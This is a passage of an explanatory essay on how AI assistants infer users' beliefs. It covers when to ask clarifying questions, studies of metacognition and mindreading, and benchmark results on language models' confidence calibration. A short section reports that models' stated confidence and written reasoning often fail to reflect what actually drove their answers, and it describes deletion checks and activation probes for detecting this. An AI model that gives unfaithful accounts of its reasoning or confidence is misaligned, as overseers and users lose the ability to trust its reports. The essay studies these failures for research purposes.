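But the question may inconvenience a hurried user more. If the inconvenience is 0.5 for someone short of time and 0.1 for anyone else, the expected inconvenience is about 0.18, and the question is no longer worth asking. The assistant should then look for a less disruptive way to find out, such as checking which file the software has open.

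Calculating the value of one question at a time can miss the value of a sequence. If the user says that the new copy is open, the probability of a real error rises only to 0.77, and the assistant may need to ask something else. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question of little value by itself can make a later one useful. It proposes training assistants to clarify requests after researchers remove details that the assistants can recover only by asking.

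### What overconfidence costs

The model in the worked case would do badly under the 0.9 rule. It would act on the ten inferences it gave 0.9 confidence and get four of them wrong, for a penalty of 4. It would ask about the other ten, for a penalty of 1, bringing the total to 5. A model that always gave 0.6 confidence would ask all 20 times, for a total penalty of 2. Constant confidence is therefore better than misleading confidence for this decision, even though it can't be used to tell cases apart.

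The model that was right nine times out of ten when it stated a confidence of 0.9, and three times out of ten when it stated 0.3, would also have a total penalty of 2, but it would ask only half as many questions as the constant model. If the penalty for each question were 0.2, its total would be 3 and the constant model's would be 4.

Overconfidence is the worse error here, because the penalty is at most 0.1 for an unnecessary question and 1 for an avoidable mistake. A developer who doesn't trust a model's confidence should therefore prefer that it ask. This advice has limits, because the rule penalizes a tenth question the same as the first, and a real user would probably have lost patience by then.

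### Experiments on asking

In deciding whether to ask, people also seem to consider both how unsure they are and how much effort it would take to answer without asking. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people imagined being, for example, a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. Participants who didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted asked more often when the list was long, and tended to read out the whole list when it was short. An assistant can likewise address two possible explanations if both have short remedies, by giving the location of the new copy and also rechecking the total.

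In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. Ratings were about 20 points higher out of 100 when there were two possible cabinets instead of one, and adding a third made no further difference. The threshold rule predicts roughly this pattern, because a confidence of one half is already low enough to justify asking. Raising the stakes, for example from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door, added only about four points. Under the rule, the stakes would matter more, though they might also matter more to people facing a real door.

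Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. In one test, correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 and correctly diagnosing a patient was worth 10. The table compares the method with the best of several simpler rules, which the researchers tuned separately for each cost. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost of a question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Value of information |
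|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until confidence reaches 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until confidence reaches 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until confidence reaches 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

Which simpler rule works best depends on the penalty for asking, so a confidence threshold tuned for one product may be wrong for another. The value-of-information method needed no tuning, but it was outperformed at the two highest penalties, and at 0.20 it did worse than asking nothing. The method asks only when it expects a gain, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The models' beliefs were reasonably calibrated for guessing animals but less so for diagnosis.

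An assistant can also act and let the user object, an option these calculations leave out. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that compares this option with asking. REVOIR keeps several weighted hypotheses about what the user wants, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a mistake, and then asks or acts depending on which has the better expected result. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

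When users could easily correct a mistake, REVOIR often calculated that a question would add nothing. In the spreadsheet example, if the penalty for a wrong guess were only 0.2 because the user would correct it, acting at a confidence of 0.65 would have an expected penalty of 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. This assumes the user stays to correct the mistake, and someone who has just written "Never mind, I'll do it myself" may not.

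Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. Longer reasoning can help a model find more in the evidence, but it can't supply a fact that only the user knows, such as how much time is left before a meeting.

When the assistant acts on a doubtful guess, it can make correction easier by stating its assumption, as in "I've assumed you have the new copy open", so the user knows exactly what to check. A percentage may suggest more precision than the assistant has, as Ulmer and colleagues warn, and a word like "possibly" is too vague.

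## How inferring a user's mind relates to metacognition

An assistant that decides whether to ask a question has to judge its own inference, which is a form of metacognition. In its 2024 note, Plastic Labs also calls working out what a user is thinking "a distinctly metacognitive task", even when the model doesn't judge how well it has done.

This is true if metacognition means thinking about any thought, which is roughly how Leer and colleagues define it. Psychologists usually reserve the word for thinking about one's own thoughts, and call thinking about other people's thoughts "mindreading" or theory of mind. The difference matters because a system could be good at one and bad at the other. The table separates three abilities, using the spreadsheet example.

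| Ability | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Inferring the user's mental state | Conclude that the user has the old copy open |
| Knowing its own mental state | Report which words in the message led it to this conclusion |
| Judging its inference about the user | Give the conclusion a 59% chance of being right |

UserHarness uses rules to infer a user's beliefs, but those rules don't report how a conclusion was reached or estimate how likely it is to be right. An assistant could also report accurately how it reached a conclusion about the user, yet be wrong and far too confident in it.

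In metacognitive prompting, a model writes down thoughts about the user, then reuses and revises them. This mostly exercises mental-state inference, but the model also has to do some judging of its inference when it lists what further information would improve its prediction. When it later notes what it got wrong, it already has the user's reply, so it is only checking its prediction against that reply.

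The technique needs hardly any self-knowledge, because the model rereads its earlier thoughts as text and could read another model's thoughts the same way. Developers could test this by swapping in another model's thoughts. If the revised predictions were just as good, the model's special access to its own thinking would not explain the method's success.

### One faculty or several

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people's knowledge of their own minds relates to their knowledge of other minds. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020) compares three positions. Peter Carruthers, who co-wrote the paper, holds that people understand themselves with the same faculty that evolved for understanding others, but with extra evidence, such as inner speech and bodily feelings. Alvin Goldman holds that self-knowledge comes first, and that people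 understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's situation. The third position is that the two abilities have separate mechanisms, so one can fail while the other works normally.

In the experiments, people looked at two patches and picked the lighter or the more densely dotted one. After each choice, they answered "Are you confident?" with yes or no. In another version, they bet on their choice by picking one of two shapes, one for a large stake and one for a small stake. Some participants also listened to recorded phrases as they worked and judged either the speaker's mental state or sex. The table shows how well people's confidence answers or bets separated their right choices from their wrong ones, with higher values meaning better separation.

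| Participants | Stated confidence | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and adolescents | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Non-autistic children and adolescents | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| Students with no second task | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| Students judging speakers' mental states | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| Adults judging speakers' sex | 1.14 | – |
| Adults judging speakers' sex, with the words in reverse order | 1.43 | – |

Stated confidence was less accurate among autistic participants, who tend to find mindreading harder, and among students who were judging someone else's mental state. Bets hardly differed in either case. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that reporting one's own confidence and reading other minds draw on the same resources, as Carruthers's view predicts.

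The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The autism experiment had 25 people in each group, and the contrast between confidence and bets barely reached statistical significance. Autistic people might also have two separate difficulties. In the table, the score was almost the same when people judged a speaker's sex from ordinary phrases as when they judged the speaker's mental state. A difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how well people had told the patches apart, and even then it was borderline. Listeners may pick up a speaker's feelings without trying, which would explain the similarity. But choosing between emotion words that change each time may simply take more attention than choosing between "male" and "female". Goldman's view also predicts interference, since understanding others would use self-knowledge.

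Other studies of autism are divided. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found that autistic adults judged their own decisions as accurately as matched non-autistic adults did, though they took longer. But *Facial mimicry and metacognitive judgments in emotion recognition* found that the more autistic traits people had, the less closely their confidence tracked their accuracy in reading other people's emotions. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* describes the overall evidence as mixed.

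Jiang, Wang and Wan (2022), in *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, scanned the brains of 28 people as they judged which way dots were moving and rated their own uncertainty. They also estimated another person's uncertainty from how hard each trial was and how long that person took. Their own uncertainty and the uncertainty they attributed to the other person were associated with activity in different brain regions. This is consistent with separate mechanisms, but a single mechanism could also produce the difference, because people felt their own uncertainty and had to infer the other person's from cues.

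Another of their findings is more relevant to assistants. The brain region that tracked people's doubt about their own decisions also tracked how unsure they were of their estimates of the other person. So judging how reliable an inference about someone else is may have more in common with judging one's own decisions than with making the inference.

Nicholson and colleagues suggest that people can bet sensibly without thinking about their own uncertainty, because an easy choice feels good and that feeling makes a risk more attractive. An assistant might similarly act more cautiously on doubtful inferences about a user without being able to report that it has doubts.

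### Knowing oneself and judging others

*Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019) gives a more detailed account of how self-knowledge could help. In its Mind-space framework, people place each mind they meet along dimensions such as suspiciousness, memory and intelligence. To infer a mental state, they combine the person's position on these dimensions with the person's situation. In the Sally-Anne story, Anne moves Sally's ball from a basket to a box while Sally is out, and the standard answer is that Sally will look in the basket. But someone who knows that Sally is very suspicious may infer that she will expect Anne to have taken the ball, and will look in the box first.

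According to this account, people who know nothing about someone assume that person has an average mind, not a copy of their own. But they have seen far more of their own mental states than of anyone else's, so they know best how a mind like theirs responds. This helps them understand people who resemble them, provided they see themselves accurately. For example, someone who is unusually suspicious but believes they are typical will misread typical people.

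A language model probably gains less from this kind of self-knowledge, because it has learned from text about many kinds of people and its own reactions may not closely resemble those of any of them. Asking what it would do in the user's place also makes perspective leakage more likely.

*Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* (Long, Cuve and colleagues, 2022) tested the part of the framework that concerns traits. The researchers recorded mock job interviews in which interviewers and candidates privately reported their thoughts, such as how well they believed they were doing. The interviewers and candidates also took personality and intelligence tests. Fifty-five viewers then watched four interviews each, and they inferred a person's thoughts more accurately when they had judged that person's traits more accurately.

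People use their confidence in an impression of someone to decide how far to rely on it. In *Metacognition facilitates theory of mind through optimal weighting of trait inferences* (2025), Long, Catmur, Fleming and Bird asked participants how confident they were in their judgements of people's traits. Participants whose confidence tracked their accuracy well were not simply better at inferring mental states. But confidence changed how much the accuracy of a trait judgement mattered for those inferences, especially in participants whose confidence was less reliable. Participants were also overconfident about people who resembled them, and more so if they had a mistaken view of themselves. An assistant that records a user as "impatient" with too much confidence will likewise rely on that judgement too heavily.

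How reliable people's confidence is also depends on whose mind they are inferring. In *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025), 142 Americans saw one opinion that a real person had expressed in a survey and predicted another on a five-point scale. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was about half as strong when that person disagreed with the participant about the first statement. Participants predicted the exact answer 44% of the time for people who agreed with them and 38% of the time for people who didn't, but their average confidence was almost the same, at 73 and 71 out of 100. These figures don't establish overconfidence, since a near miss counted as wrong and the confidence scale didn't ask for a probability.

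When Payne and colleagues told participants about eight of their mistakes, the participants became less confident in their judgments of other people. Their accuracy did not improve, and neither did their sense of which answers were right. A developer who only tells a model that it often misreads users may get the same result.

In a second experiment, 90 people learned whether each of their predictions was right and could then change it. This improved their accuracy about the people they were predicting and helped them adjust their confidence about people who disagreed with them. Part of the gain in accuracy does not require insight into anyone, because a participant who learns that a prediction is wrong has only four options left.

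### Belief and confidence in 54 models

If the two abilities depend on each other in language models, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. *CogBattery*, from July 2026, offers some evidence because it gave the same 54 models both belief tests and confidence tests. It also compares the models with people who took the original versions of the tests. The calibration items are two-choice questions in French, each followed by a confidence rating.

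| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on false-belief stories | 0.772 | 0.983 |
| Accuracy on true-belief stories | 0.892 | 0.988 |
| Accuracy on calibration items | 0.659 | 0.722 |
| Average confidence on calibration items | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.573 | 0.714 |

The last row is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence was unrelated to whether it was right would score 0.5, and the average model scored not far above that. On this measure, 47 of the 54 models did worse than people. Only 21 models were both less accurate and more confident than people, so the averages don't describe a typical model.

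*CogBattery* reports no correlation between the belief scores and the confidence scores, but larger models did better on both. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters averaged about 0.905 on false-belief stories and 0.688 on separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all 13 tasks, a single dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in the models' scores, and scores on that dimension rose steeply with model size. Belief and confidence scores could both improve because larger models are better at most things, so the shared trend doesn't show that one ability supports the other. A more informative test would be whether, among models of the same size and general ability, those whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones also infer beliefs better.

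Tasks that psychologists put in the same category, such as the two confidence tasks, correlated no more strongly with each other on average than tasks from different categories did. If confidence is not clearly one ability in these models, its relation to belief inference may depend on which confidence task a researcher chooses.

The results are also a poor guide to the strongest assistants. All 54 models tested have weights that anyone can download, the largest has 141 billion parameters, and only three reasoned at length before answering. The gap in confidence was already small among the nine larger models, and its uncertainty range included zero.

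An assistant also needs to detect when it has misread a person, and general questions in French don't test that. *CogBattery* includes a belief test from a study in which people also rated their confidence, but it leaves those ratings out of the version for models. Restoring them would directly test whether a model can identify which of its inferences about other minds are likely to be wrong.

### When a report leaves something out

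The probabilities that models assign to their answers contain a usable signal of their mistakes, but their stated confidence does not reflect it well. *CogBattery* compared the two measures in the 41 models whose probabilities were available for enough calibration items. The probabilities scored 0.763 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence scored 0.569 on the same questions. Within a typical model, the two measures were only weakly related.

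The models did even worse when they had to classify strings of letters and then bet on their answers, with 37 of the 54 always betting the same amount. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always made the low bet. The researchers then labelled the two bets A and B, and tried each letter for each amount. Of the 51 models they retested, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. If that letter stood for the low bet, a developer could easily mistake the preference for a report of low confidence.

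Even so, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that some models rely on their confidence when deciding whether to decline a question. Like people placing bets, models can use their confidence this way without reporting it accurately.

Written explanations raise the same problem. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Leer and colleagues remarked in 2023 that models often disregard their own step-by-step reasoning, especially in theory-of-mind tasks. When this happens, the reasoning is not a faithful explanation, however sensible it looks. Leer and colleagues gave no figures, and the models of that time are long out of date.

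Jev's choices changed greatly when researchers swapped the reasons attached to its options, so written reasons can influence an answer. But because another model had written those reasons, the experiment doesn't show whether a model's explanation of its own inference is faithful.

A developer can check whether an assistant accurately explains its inference about a user by changing the evidence. Suppose the assistant says it suspects a real error because the user wrote "the new total is 40 short". The developer deletes the word "new" and the figure, then runs the assistant again. If its confidence in a real error stays the same, the cited evidence made no difference. The developer can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the user's name. If the inference changes, the explanation left out something that affected it.

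An inference could pass both checks and still be wrong. Claude may well have described its reasoning accurately when it called the story about Adu's flower a classic false-belief task, but its answer was wrong.

### What self-knowledge would have to add

A system can have a reliable account of its own workings if its developers write one. Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe such a system in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Their agent, SAMI, suggests contacts to students on an online master's course, using facts it extracts from their posts. In one example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta and were born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as their current location. When the student objects, a second layer of the program consults a description of SAMI's steps, traces the mistake to the step that extracts facts, corrects the record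 and explains the error to the student.

The explanation identifies which step failed, but not why the language model mistook a birthplace for a current location. The correction didn't require self-knowledge, because the student had supplied the right answer. Self-knowledge would help if SAMI then searched other students' records for birthplaces it had also stored as current locations.

A language model's report about itself may be no better than an outsider's guess. Morris and colleagues dealt with this problem in people by having observers guess a participant's reasons from the participant's choices. Researchers could similarly give a second model the first one's conversations and answers, then have both predict how the first would respond to a slightly different message. The first model shows introspection only if it predicts its own behaviour better than the second does.

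Even that would improve inferences about users only if the model's reports also identified the inferences it gets wrong, and if acting on those reports raised accuracy more than the same amount of ordinary extra reasoning would. Faithful explanations would also have to improve accuracy. If an assistant discarded every inference whose explanation failed the deletion check, the remaining inferences should match users' own reports more often than the full set did.

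Developers can also study what a model infers about a user without relying on the model's own reports. As a model reads a message, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the user from these activations, such as which file the user has open. But a successful probe may only be detecting telltale words in the message. To rule this out, developers would need conversations that end in the same message, such as "It's still wrong", but differ in what the user saw earlier.

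Researchers would also have to change the relevant activations and see whether the reply changes, because a model may represent a user's belief without using it. A probe would be most useful when its reading conflicted with the reply. If the activations indicated that the user had the old copy of a file open, but the assistant was about to apologise for a mistake in the new copy, the software could hold back the apology and check which copy was open. This would not require the model to have any self-knowledge.
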